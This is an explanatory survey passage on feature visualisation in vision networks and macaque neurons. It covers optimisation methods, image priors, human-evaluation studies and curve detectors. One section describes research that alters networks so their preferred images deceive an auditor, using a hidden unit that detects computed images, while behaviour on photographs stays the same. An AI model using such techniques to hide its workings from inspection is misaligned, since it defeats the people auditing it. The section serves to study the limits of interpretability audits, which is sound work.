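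### The objective and the search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, treated the search as a problem of maximisation. If *x* is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for that image, the task is to find the *x* that makes *a*(*x*) as large as possible. Most later versions subtract a penalty and maximise

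*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

The function *R* is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, such as those with extreme pixel values, and the number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against activation. The computer then climbs towards a maximum by gradient ascent:

1. It starts with an image, usually random noise.
2. It runs the image through the network and records the unit's activation.
3. It uses backpropagation to calculate the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the objective would rise if that value increased.
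4. It changes every pixel value slightly, in proportion to the gradient.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the activation reaches a chosen level or a set number of steps has passed.

Training a network works in nearly the same way, except that training changes the weights and feature visualisation changes the image.

### Two small cases

A simple example uses the edge filter from the earlier sections, with −1, 0, 1 in every row and no rectifier. Pixel values here are differences from mid-grey, so negative values are darker than mid-grey. Without a penalty there is no best image, because doubling the contrast always doubles the output. The penalty in this example is half the image's energy, which is the sum of its squared pixel values. The gradient is then the filter minus the current image, so a step of half the gradient moves the image halfway to the filter. From a uniform mid-grey start,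 the activation is 3 after one step, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three. It approaches 6 as the image approaches the filter.

This unit's preferred image is therefore the filter itself, and no other image with the same energy activates the unit as strongly. An image with all its energy in the bright right-hand column produces an activation of only about 4.2. The striped filters in AlexNet's first layer are also preferred images for the same reason. Deeper units have no single filter over the pixels, so their preferred images must be found by searching.

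A unit could instead output the larger of two responses, one from this filter and one from the same filter rotated by 90 degrees. A vertical edge pattern and a horizontal one could each raise its output to 6, but at each step the gradient depends only on the filter with the larger response. If the starting noise gives 0.2 for the vertical filter and 0.1 for the horizontal one, the first step raises the vertical response to 3.1 and lowers the horizontal response to 0.05. The search ends at the vertical pattern, and a viewer can't tell from that image that a horizontal edge would have worked equally well.

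Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, criticised Erhan's method for needing a carefully chosen starting image and giving no information about a unit's invariances. Le and colleagues had tried in 2010 to find these invariances by measuring how the response changes near the best image, but Zeiler and Fergus considered the invariances of deep units too complex for that. For example, if the image shown to the two-filter unit changes gradually from the vertical pattern to the horizontal one at constant energy, the response falls from 6 to about 4.2 halfway and then returns to 6. Measurements near the vertical pattern would detect the fall but miss the return to 6.

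### Images for whole categories

Erhan's group had worked with networks trained without labels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network much like AlexNet, trained on labelled photographs. Because each output unit had a known category, they could generate the network's image of a category directly. They penalised the image's energy, as in the small cases above, and started from an image of zeros. During training they had subtracted the average photograph from every input, so they added the average back to the finished image. Each picture combined several aspects of its category.

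They also had to choose what to maximise. The network first gives each category a score and then converts the scores into probabilities:

*P*ᵢ = exp(*S*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*S*ⱼ)

Simonyan and colleagues maximised a category's score rather than its probability, because the probability can rise just because other categories' scores fall. Suppose three categories each have a score of 2, and so a probability of one third. If two of the scores fall to −2, the third category's probability rises to 96 per cent although its own score has not changed. To raise the score, the search has to add evidence for the category itself. When Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less clear.

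Nguyen and colleagues suggest another reason for the poor pictures. The gradient of a probability contains the probability itself as a factor, which is tiny at the start if a thousand categories share the total. The gradient of the logarithm doesn't have this factor, and they found that maximising the logarithm works well. An image made by maximising the "hartebeest" score may also activate the "impala" unit, whereas maximising the logarithm of the probability favours features that distinguish the two antelopes, so the picture depends partly on which other categories the network has.

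### Why the search produces noise

Without a strong enough restriction on the image, the search usually ends in fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image computed for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit. The network classified it as a bell pepper, but a person would not recognise anything in it. A search that starts from a photograph can change it so slightly that a person still sees, for example, a school bus, while the network labels it "ostrich". Such an image is called an adversarial example.

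A unit with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies the values of two neighbouring pixels by 3 and −2 and adds the results. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually almost equal, so for most photographs the unit behaves as if it measured brightness. But with the same energy penalty as before, its preferred image has pixel values of 3 and −2, a bright pixel beside a dark one. That image gives an activation of 13, while two equal pixels with the same energy give about 2.5. Training on photographs does little to remove such a response, because the pattern hardly ever occurs in them.

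In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point to another cause of the noise. Pooling, and filters that move several pixels at a time, create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the search then adds to the image. They do not claim to understand the noise fully. The unit really does respond to the noise, so the search has not failed, but the noise is a poor guide to what the unit responds to in photographs. Later methods restrict the search to images that look more like photographs.

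### Smoothness penalties

One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced a penalty of this kind, called total variation, in 2015. The table shows what happens to the two-pixel unit if the objective also subtracts a multiple of the squared difference between its pixels. The table also includes a second unit with the same weights in reverse order.

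| Weight of the smoothness penalty | Preferred image, weights 3 and −2 | Preferred image, weights −2 and 3 | Activation of either unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, −2 | −2, 3 | 13 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1 |

The penalty removes the sharp contrast, but it also removes most of the difference between the two units' images. The images are opposites without the penalty, but with the heaviest penalty (bottom row) both are nearly even grey patches, which show more about the penalty than about either unit.

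Other researchers blur the image a little at every step, which has a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such measures to produce more recognisable pictures. These measures all weaken edges along with the noise, because both are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter reduces this problem by smoothing even areas while preserving strong edges. *SALVE* (2025) still uses the same basic method, combining penalties on energy and total variation with random transformations of the image.

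### Random shifts and DeepDream

Researchers can move the image by a random amount before each step instead of penalising fine patterns. If a checkerboard moves by one pixel, its bright squares land where the dark ones were, so a change that raises the unit's activation at one step tends to lower it at another. Only patterns that activate the unit in many positions build up. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps. These random changes make the image a somewhat less precise guide to what the unit prefers. For example, even if a unit stops responding when an edge turns by a few degrees, the method will favour an image that still activates it after such turns.

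Random shifts came from the work behind DeepDream. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) presented pictures made at Google with related methods. Two weeks later, their follow-up post, *DeepDream* (2015), provided a code example. DeepDream starts from a photograph and maximises the sum of the squared activations across a whole layer. Squaring gives more influence to units that are already active, so a unit with an activation of 3 has three times the weight in the gradient of one with an activation of 1. If a cloud weakly activates units that respond to birds, the search makes the cloud more birdlike, which activates those units more strongly and increases their influence at the next step.

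The pictures attracted a lot of interest, partly as art. They are weaker evidence about single units than ordinary preferred images are, because they depend on the photograph and on every unit in the layer.

### Waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, some coarse and some fine. Each wave has a strength, called its magnitude, and a phase, which sets where its bright and dark bands fall. Photographs have most of their energy in the coarse waves. In a method called Fourier parameterisation, Olah and colleagues had the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels, and scaled the waves so that the coarse ones change more readily. They treated colours in a similar way.

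In principle, the change affects the path the search takes but not which images score highest. But the objective has many local maxima, so a different path can lead to a different image. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their method only reached the same images sooner or also favoured smoother ones.

The recipe worked less well on later, larger networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to compute images for all thousand categories of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of each wave at its average over a large collection of photographs and lets the search change only the phases. They let the phases vary because people recognise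 objects mainly by phase. MACO also needs only two random changes at each step, added noise and a crop that keeps about a quarter of the image on average.

Six other classifiers gave the intended label to 82 to 97 per cent of the MACO images made for a large convolutional network, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the older Fourier method. This is good evidence that the MACO images look like their categories, but not that they reveal what is peculiar to the network under study, because the other classifiers would probably mislabel an image that faithfully showed one network's peculiarities.

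Another of their experiments measured how much making the images more realistic lowered the category score. With both random crops and noise, the average score was about 5. It rose to 8.2 without the crops and to 11.7 without either, while the images became less like photographs. Fel and colleagues accept that a visualisation may have to depart from the wave magnitudes of photographs to reveal some of what a network relies on.

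MACO's results also depend on which units it is applied to. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, computed images for the six units that contributed most to a prediction and tested whether the images preserved what had driven the prediction. For a convolutional network, 92 per cent of the images led to the right category, compared with only 11 per cent for a vision transformer. The transformer's figure rose to 99 per cent when they replaced the units with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to re-express a layer's activations so that only a few features are active at once.

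### Image generators

A stronger restriction is to let another network draw the picture. Nguyen and several colleagues did this in 2016 with a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into an image. They trained it to rebuild photographs from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet and to make the results look real. If *G*(*h*) is the image the generator draws from the code *h*, the search maximises

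*a*(*G*(*h*)) − *R*(*h*)

The gradient passes back through the studied network and then through the generator, and each step changes the code while both networks stay fixed. Changing one number in the code can alter a whole object rather than a single pixel. Earlier pictures for "bell pepper" often had pieces of pepper scattered about, but the generator's had more natural colours and more coherent shapes. A second version later that year used a learned model of which codes are realistic and added noise at each step, which made the pictures more varied.

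A generator makes it harder to tell where a detail came from. If a picture shows a pepper with a stem, the unit may respond to stems, or the generator may draw stems on all peppers. To test whether their generator could draw things it had not learned from photographs, Nguyen and colleagues trained a copy of CaffeNet on images with the colour channels in the wrong order. The preferred images for its units had the same wrong colours, so the generator can reproduce at least one unnatural property of the network being studied. This does not show whether any particular stem or shadow comes from the unit, and Nguyen and colleagues list the problem as unsolved.

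They also describe both penalties and generators as priors, or assumptions about which images are likely before the unit is taken into account. A search with no penalty treats all images as equally likely, and a penalty on energy treats images as less likely the further their pixel values are from average.

### Staying close to natural images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the prior instead of adding it as a correction. They object that the single image with the highest score may be very unlike the images that typically activate a unit. They therefore look for a whole collection of images, described by a probability *q*(*x*) for each image. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of the image among natural images, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

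Σ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*))

measures how far the collection departs from them. It is zero when the two agree. Among all collections whose average activation reaches a chosen level, Zhou and colleagues take the one with the smallest divergence. Its form is

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(β*a*(*x*))

where β is larger if the chosen level is higher. Suppose 90 per cent of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 9 per cent give 1 and 1 per cent give 2. With β = 3, the shares become 13, 27 and 60 per cent, so the rare images that activate the unit most make up the majority, but the others do not disappear.

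They draw images from such a collection with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and push each step towards higher activation. They tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. Their images scored higher than MACO's on two automatic measures of image quality at about the same activation, and a small group of raters found them clearer. The quality scores are weak evidence that the images represent the features better, because a diffusion model produces good-looking pictures whatever feature guides it. The method is also slower than ordinary optimisation.

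In the formula, *q*(*x*) is zero whenever *p*(*x*) is zero, so a prior can exclude an image however strongly it activates the unit. The pattern that most activates the two-pixel unit would be almost absent from such a collection. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss evidence that the network uses but that looks unnatural. The same concern applies to *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026), which also uses a diffusion model but edits the image's code directly, without a separate search for each picture.

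### Photographs that activate a unit

The strictest way to keep preferred images natural is to select real photographs instead of computing images. A researcher can run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, often the top nine. For the two-filter unit, this would probably find both vertical and horizontal edges, which a single search cannot do. The researcher can also look at photographs that activate the unit only moderately, to see how its response fades.

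The photographs that activate a unit most contain many things at once, and they are limited to what the collection includes. If a unit responds to the texture of fur, most of these photographs will show whole animals. An image computed by optimisation should contain only what raises the unit's activation and whatever the prior adds. Olah and colleagues consider this the main advantage of optimisation, because it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause.

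Zeiler and Fergus still used photographs, but they traced each activation back to the pixels that caused it. For each feature map, they took the nine photographs that activated it most. To trace an activation, their procedure sets all others in the layer to zero and works backwards through the network. At each pooling step, it puts the value back where the maximum had been, a position recorded during the forward pass. It then replaces negative values with zero and applies the layer's filters in reverse, repeating these steps until it reaches the image.

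The result looks like a fragment of the photograph, showing the structures that contributed to the activation. Units in the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, some in the fourth to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background. To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of photographs with a grey square. In the examples they showed, the activation dropped sharply when the square hid the region that appeared in the projection.

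Simonyan and colleagues showed that this projection is almost the same calculation as the gradient used in feature visualisation. The two calculations differ only at the rectifier, where the gradient calculation blocks the backward signal if the original signal was negative, and the projection blocks it if the backward signal is itself negative. Zeiler and Fergus calculated the projection once for a real photograph, whereas feature visualisation follows the gradient for many steps to an image that need not resemble any photograph. A projection therefore explains why a unit responded to a particular photograph, but cannot reveal a pattern missing from the collection of photographs.

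### Several images for one unit

Researchers have also tried to make feature visualisation show more than one of the patterns that activate a unit, an approach called multifaceted visualisation. Searches that start from different noise tend to end in similar images, so in 2016 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune sorted training photographs into groups, averaged each group and started one search from each average. Another of Nguyen's methods activates two units together. Maximising "castle" and "candle" gives something like a castle on fire, while "piano" and "candle" give a candle on a piano, so the two pictures show different candles.

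Olah and colleagues compute several images at once and add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For one unit, an ordinary search had produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. The varied images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars.

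The researcher, however, chooses how many images to make, so their number does not show how many patterns the unit responds to. Even if a unit responds to only one pattern, the added term forces its images to differ. Olah and colleagues found that this can introduce unrelated details such as eyes, so they used photographs to check what the varied images suggested.

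## What a preferred image tells us about a unit

Researchers compute preferred images mainly to learn what a unit responds to in ordinary photographs. They must infer this, because the search is only for an image that activates the unit very strongly, often more strongly than any photograph does. If a unit's preferred image shows feathers, the unit may respond to feathers in photographs, or the search may have found a pattern unrelated to what activates the unit in photographs.

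### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's preferred image can be completely misleading about how the unit responds to photographs. They altered trained networks so that the preferred images changed while the activations for photographs stayed almost the same.

Their first method adds a few units to InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In their example, the network has one unit for feathers and one for doughnuts. They trained an extra unit to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by feature visualisation. This is an easy task, because the search starts from noise and its images look unlike photographs at every step. The rest of the circuit works as follows:

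1. One new unit copies the activation of the doughnut unit, but subtracts a large number, say 1,000, if the input is a photograph.
2. Another copies the activation of the feather unit, but subtracts 1,000 if the input is a computed image.
3. The rectifier turns negative results into zero, and a final unit adds the two copies.

In one circuit, the final unit outputs a feather unit's activation for photographs and a doughnut unit's activation for computed images. If those activations are 8 and 3, the final unit outputs 8 for a photograph and 3 for a computed image. In photographs it responds only to feathers, but the search for its preferred image can raise its activation only by adding doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues built such a circuit for every unit in the last layer, giving each unit another unit's preferred image. With a small change, they could also make the preferred images show the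 *Mona Lisa*. Altering the whole layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

The second method relies on preferred images usually activating a unit much more strongly than photographs do, so it doesn't need a unit that recognises computed images. In ResNet-50, another convolutional classifier, Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero for every photograph in the training set and become active only when activation rises above the range those photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same preferred image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

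These experiments show that an auditor cannot rely on preferred images to check a network that someone else trained. They do not show that preferred images usually mislead, because ordinary networks don't contain circuits built to deceive. But they raise the possibility that an ordinary network processes computed images and photographs along different routes.

### How an unaltered network processes preferred images

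Geirhos and colleagues looked for such a difference in the original InceptionV1. They used its output units because each has a known category. For every layer, they used a rank correlation to measure how similarly two images activate the layer's units. The correlation is high if the same units are most active for both images. They scaled the results so that 1 is the usual similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is that between photographs of different categories.

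A preferred image for "cat" that activated the same units as photographs of cats would score close to 1 in every layer. Averaged over all categories, the score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In most layers, a preferred image was therefore no more similar to photographs of its own category than a photograph of an airplane is to a photograph of a cat.

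Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their result supports a narrower conclusion, that the search reaches a high activation largely by a different route through the network than natural images do. Some difference is expected, since photographs of cats often share sofas, floors and natural lighting, which a preferred image is supposed to leave out. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in simple features such as texture, but argue that the middle layers, where other researchers have described units for parts of objects, should respond similarly if both images show a cat's paws. That is reasonable, and the middle layers did not respond similarly. But the test covered only output units and one visualisation method, and a low score could mean either that the image shows the wrong features or that it shows the right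 ones in an unnatural arrangement.

### What the extremes of a unit can guarantee

A better search might produce images that pass this test, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a person could conclude from a perfect search. In their theorem, the person knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. The person must then predict the unit's activation for any other image.

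Suppose the activation ranges from 0 to 1. A person who ignores the images and always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The theorem shows that no method of prediction based on the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any method there is a possible unit, with the same two images and activations, for which the method is wrong by at least 0.5 on some image. A second theorem shows that someone who sees the two images cannot even be sure whether another image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

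Two units can have the same preferred image but respond differently to other images. For example, an image might have two pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One unit outputs 0.9 times the first pixel plus 0.1 times the second, and another unit has these weights reversed. Both have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

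The theorems apply whether the person knows nothing about the unit, knows that it belongs to a neural network trained to reduce its errors on data, or knows that its activation never falls when a pixel becomes brighter. The full guarantee exists only for units too simple to need visualising, such as those whose activation is constant or changes linearly with a single number. A person can also reliably answer the easier question of whether an activation is nearer the unit's maximum or minimum, if the activation can change only slowly between similar images and the person knows how slowly.

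These conditions are also strict because the prediction must hold for every possible image, including noise, and the person sees only two images and no photographs. The search may also use any pixel values in the allowed range. With the penalty on energy from the previous section, the two example units would have different preferred images, with pixel values of 0.9 and 0.1 in one and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. A person who knew that both units were weighted sums could then work out the weights exactly. The theorems rule out a guarantee for units in general, but they don't establish how often preferred images mislead people about photographs.

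### Can people use preferred images to predict activations?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with units of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least. These reference images were either all computed or all photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The experimenters made this choice as easy as they could by taking one photograph from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom.

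In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues used a different task to test Olah and colleagues' claim that preferred images isolate the cause of a response. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a square patch, placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. The table gives the share of correct answers, which would be 50 per cent for guessing.

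| Experiment | With preferred images | With photographs | Without reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 participants | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 participants | 72% | 91% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), 50 participants per condition | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

In the first task, preferred images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. Participants who saw photographs were also more confident and answered almost four seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people, and units the experimenters had picked for their clear preferred images were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

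This task may unfairly favour photographs, because a participant can match one dog with another without knowing which feature of dogs the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues reply that the images are meant to explain how units respond to natural pictures. That justifies the comparison, but a high score still doesn't show that participants identified the feature.

Matching whole objects is less useful in the task with covered photographs, and there the advantage of photographs disappeared. Preferred images had no advantage either, although this was the kind of question they were supposed to help with most. Without any reference images, a person who always chose the copy with the main object still visible would have been right 63 per cent of the time. The patches had a fixed size and could cover several features at once, so the task may have missed some of what participants understood.

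In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped more than preferred images in every network for which they had both. Newer and more accurate networks were no easier to understand than InceptionV1.

### A flaw in the two-choice task

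In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that participants can score above chance in the two-choice task without understanding the unit. The researchers replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it responds to. Participants should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, probably because they could still use the least activating photographs to rule out one choice.

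This flaw matters most for comparisons between networks. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the vision transformer 80 per cent, but ResNet-50 was about 23 points above its own baseline and the transformer about 26 points above its own, so their order reverses. The flaw is less of a problem for comparing preferred images with photographs, because Borowski and colleagues also tested people who saw only strongly activating reference images and so had no weakly activating images to help them rule out a choice. With one such reference image, participants scored 73 per cent if it was a photograph and 64 per cent if it was computed.

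Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and 377 participants passed the quality checks. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86. The four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and about 80. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score, so a feature can seem clear to people who misunderstand it. Every participant saw a preferred image together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in them, so the study does not show how much the preferred image contributed.

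### Moderate activations

Photographs that activate a unit as strongly as possible are rare by definition. Borowski and colleagues point out that a preferred image can miss a feature that produces, for example, 70 per cent of the maximum activation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for lighthouses, which appear in one in 10,000 photographs, and 7 for chimneys, which appear in one in 100. Its preferred image will show a lighthouse, but chimneys contribute 70 times as much to its total activation across all the photographs.

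In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested moderate activations in ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP by making the two-choice task harder. They took the more activating photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's range rather than the top. Participants who had seen preferred images then scored close to chance, and scores with photographs as references also dropped sharply. Preferred images are therefore of some help in understanding a unit's strongest responses, but of little help with responses only slightly weaker.

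Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair, because a unit might respond to different features at different strengths. They found no separate peaks in the distribution of activations and took this as a sign that photographs that moderately activate the unit do so for the same reasons as those that activate it most. This is weak evidence, since the activations for two features can overlap and form a single smooth distribution.

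### Units that respond to an absence

A preferred image also doesn't show what lowers a unit's activation. Suppose one unit measures the amount of reddish fur in an image, and another measures reddish fur minus twice the activation of a unit for spaniel snouts. The search produces the same image for both, fur with no snout. But if a photograph has a fur activation of 5 and a snout activation of 2, the first unit's activation is 5 and the second's is 1.

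In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the picture lowers the unit's activation. They propose running feature visualisation in reverse to find images that minimise the unit's value before the rectifier sets negative values to zero. Olah and colleagues had already computed such images but not used them to look for absences.

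To test whether trained networks have such units, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photographs that most activate each unit in a late layer. They pasted a small patch into a corner of each photograph and measured the average activation again. In VGG19, a convolutional classifier, the average was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. With a patch showing what activated the unit least, it fell to 0.94. In ResNet-50 the corresponding averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Random patches had little effect, so the pasting itself did not cause most of the drop.

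Some of these units seem to help distinguish similar categories. One unit in ResNet-50 responds to features of Border Collies, while features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, lower its activation. Hesse and colleagues judged such examples by eye, so it is unclear how common this pattern is. Their patch experiment, however, shows that naming a unit after its preferred image alone can leave out much of its behaviour.

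### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The best evidence that preferred images can show what a unit detects comes from ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argued that each unit detects curves of a particular orientation. Every search for a preferred image produced a curve, even when the objective rewarded differences between images.

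Cammarata and colleagues then studied how one of the units responds to pieces of photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 pieces by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves like the preferred image, imperfect curves, curves with a very different orientation, and pictures without a curve. The groups matched the activations well. Curves like the preferred image gave the highest activations, imperfect curves gave weaker ones, and curves with a very different orientation gave the most negative values before the rectifier.

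Many of the most activating photographs showed clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To test this, the team drew simple curves and varied one property at a time. Some of these drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and the most effective ones had about the same orientation and curvature as the preferred image. Colour and brightness made little difference. Drawings of angles activated the unit less, but the activation rose as the team rounded the corner into a curve.

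The team also rotated photographs of curves and plotted each unit's activation against the angle, much as a physiologist measures a cell's response to a rotating line. Each unit's activation peaked at its own orientation, and as it fell on either side, another unit's rose.

The network's weights provided a different kind of evidence. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network builds its curve units from earlier units for lines and edges. They then set the weights of a small network by hand to build curve units in the same way. These units responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's did, over a range of sizes and orientations. This supports the explanation more than another set of pictures would, because units built from a wrong account of the weights would probably have behaved differently.

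Some doubts remain about weak activations. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the studied unit's total activation. The team suspects much of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed, since it found curves in many of these pictures when it traced the activations back through the network. But the tracing uses feature visualisation, so it is not independent evidence. The units are also fragile, because tiny changes in the orientation of a drawn curve can change the activation by several standard deviations.

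Curves are also unusually easy to test because a computer can draw them at any angle and size, which can't be done as precisely with a dog's head. Even so, the work on ten units took months, and InceptionV1 has about seven thousand units. Many of the others respond to several unrelated things, which *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes as a major barrier to the original project. That paper therefore uses sparse autoencoders to re-examine the network's early layers.

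### Confirming what a preferred image suggests

A preferred image gives a sound hypothesis if searches from different starting points agree and photographs that strongly activate the unit contain the same feature. The hypothesis must also be precise enough that a new picture could prove it wrong. "Responds to curves that open downwards, whatever their colour" is precise enough, while "responds to something like fur" barely is. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using preferred images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

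To confirm the hypothesis, researchers need pictures that the search did not produce, including some that show the feature without its usual surroundings, such as a drawn curve that is not part of a clock, and some that show similar shapes, such as angles. They should also check photographs that activate the unit moderately and images that lower its activation. For example, one unit in the layer after the curve detectors seemed to respond to upward curves, but it also responded to two other orientations, which was puzzling. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

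Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, automated part of this work. Their method starts from photographs that strongly activate a unit and uses CLIP to propose descriptions of what they have in common. An image generator then draws new pictures from each description, and the researchers measure how often these strongly activate the unit. For one unit in a small convolutional network, the photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The pictures of beards strongly activated the unit 26% of the time and the pictures of coats 98%, so the researchers kept only the second description.

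The same test could check a description based on a preferred image. It would reveal a mistake like the doughnuts in the altered InceptionV1, because realistic pictures of doughnuts would not activate the feather unit. But a high rate for curly coats does not prove that the unit is responding to the coat rather than the rest of the dog, or that it would not respond to a woollen rug.

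## Preferred images for living neurons

Researchers can search for the preferred images of brain cells as well as network units. In a network, the search follows a gradient calculated from the weights. Researchers cannot calculate this gradient directly for a cell in the cortex because nobody knows the strengths of all the connections between the eye and the cell. Some therefore let the cell's own firing guide the search. Others train a network to predict the cell's responses, use it to compute an image, and then show that image to the animal. The image is only a prediction of what the cell prefers, and the cell may not respond to it.

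### Images guided by a cell's firing

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used the first approach in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of macaque monkeys. Their pictures came from an image generator that Nguyen and colleagues had already used for artificial units. Without a gradient, they improved the generator's codes by a genetic algorithm, a search by selection and random change:

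1. The generator draws 40 pictures, which at the start are random grey textures.
2. The monkey looks at a fixed point while each picture appears for a tenth of a second.
3. The computer counts the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after each picture appears and subtracts the background activity.
4. It keeps the ten codes that drew the most spikes and makes 30 new ones by mixing successful codes and changing some of their numbers at random.
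5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 250 rounds, which takes one to three hours.

The team first tried the method on units in CaffeNet, without using the network's weights. For most units, the evolved picture produced a higher activation than any of 1.4 million photographs.

They then ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, recording from single cells at some sites and from several cells together at others. The response to the evolved pictures changed significantly in 45 experiments, and the average rise in each animal was between 25 and 84 spikes a second. They also showed ordinary pictures in between for comparison. The strongest response to an evolved picture was significantly higher than the strongest response to an ordinary one in 24 experiments, significantly lower in one, and not significantly different in the other 21.

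This comparison may favour the evolved pictures slightly. A long experiment could try about 7,500 of them, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be high partly by luck. The team tested one cell more fairly by returning to it two days later and showing it 2,550 ordinary pictures and the best evolved picture from each round, 10 to 12 times each. The pictures from late rounds still drew the larger responses. They showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots, and searches on other days gave similar results. Among the ordinary pictures, the cell preferred monkeys' faces and torsos. The evolved shape fits that preference, but would be hard to name without seeing the photographs.

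In a few experiments, ordinary pictures drew stronger responses than the evolved ones. At one recording site, photographs of one of the monkeys' caretakers in a mask and gown drew about four more spikes a second than the evolved pictures did.

Ponce and colleagues also tested whether an evolved picture predicts responses to photographs, something preferred images for artificial units often do poorly. They measured similarity with a late layer of AlexNet and picked the ten photographs most like the evolved picture, ten from the middle of the range and ten of the least similar. In the three monkeys tested, the most similar photographs drew the strongest responses. The evolved pictures therefore contain information about ordinary vision, though only enough to sort photographs into broad groups.

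When the team moved, resized and rotated the pictures, the cells' order of preference changed less for ordinary pictures than for evolved ones. Measured invariance therefore depends partly on how well the test pictures suit the cell.

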